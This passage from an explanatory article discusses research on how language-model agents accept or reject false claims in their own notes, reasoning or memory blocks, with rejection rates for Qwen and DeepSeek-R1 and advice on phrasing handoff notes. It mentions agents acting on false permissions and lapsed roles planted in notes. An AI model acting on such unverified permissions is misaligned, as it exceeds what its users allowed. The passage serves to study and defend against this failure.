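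Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check their own steps but have trouble treating one of them as a separate claim to name and reject. They suspect that training gives models more practice responding to users and tools than criticizing their own reasoning. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. They looked for a sign of it in Qwen's internal representations and found nothing that predicted whether the model would reject a particular claim.

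Silent correction does no harm in an arithmetic problem, where only the answer counts, but in a notes file it leaves the error in place for the next session. If the agent explicitly states "line 3 is wrong", it or the software around it can correct that line.

The gap may be smaller in newer models. In a small check with 57 trials, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, rejected the false claim every time under every label. But this kind of training doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. Qwen3 with reasoning turned on rejected 53% of the claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning and 83% when they also appeared in a memory block.

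### "You wrote this" and one's own turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own earlier turn, but that telling a model the action was its own has little effect.

Developers can therefore vary stated authorship and position in the conversation separately. A handoff note can arrive as a user message introduced with "written by you before a context reset", which tells the agent that it wrote the note but keeps the note out of the agent's own turn. A summary under the assistant label appears in the agent's turn even if nobody mentions authorship. So a developer can truthfully tell an agent that it wrote its notes without putting them in its own turn, where it may be least likely to criticize them. How much this matters after a reset is uncertain, because Chen's models had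 the problem and their reasoning in context, and a resumed agent doesn't.

Putting the notes in a user message again creates a risk that line 2, the false approval, will pass for the user's own words. Chen and colleagues mention evidence that most instruction-trained models favor a user's assertions over an assistant's. In principle, a memory block avoids both this risk and the leniency.

Avoiding leniency doesn't ensure that the agent checks anything. Every condition in Chen's experiment ended with a request for an audit, and the models could redo the calculation from the problem itself. The agents that acted on false permissions and lapsed roles also received those notes from outside their own turns. In the basic tests, nobody asked them to check the notes, they had no other record to compare them with, and confident wording made matters worse. A model that is good at rejecting false memories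 when asked to check them can therefore still believe one when it isn't asked.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues added false claims to problems the models had solved correctly. With the ordinary audit request, the models' final answers adopted a claim under an outside label at most 3.3% of the time, but Qwen adopted claims from its own reasoning 83% of the time on arithmetic. That is hard to reconcile with its 77% accuracy in the main experiment, although the two tests selected their problems differently. The wording of the request also made a large difference. When it told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it, Qwen adopted claims in the memory block 70% of the time, up from 3.3%.

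A developer who introduces an agent's notes as "your verified memory" could accidentally have the same effect. A safer introduction would be, "These notes come from earlier in this task and may contain errors. Before you skip or delete anything because of a note, look for evidence outside the notes. If a note is wrong, name it and correct the file." After reading line 5, the agent would then look for the backup, whoever wrote the line.
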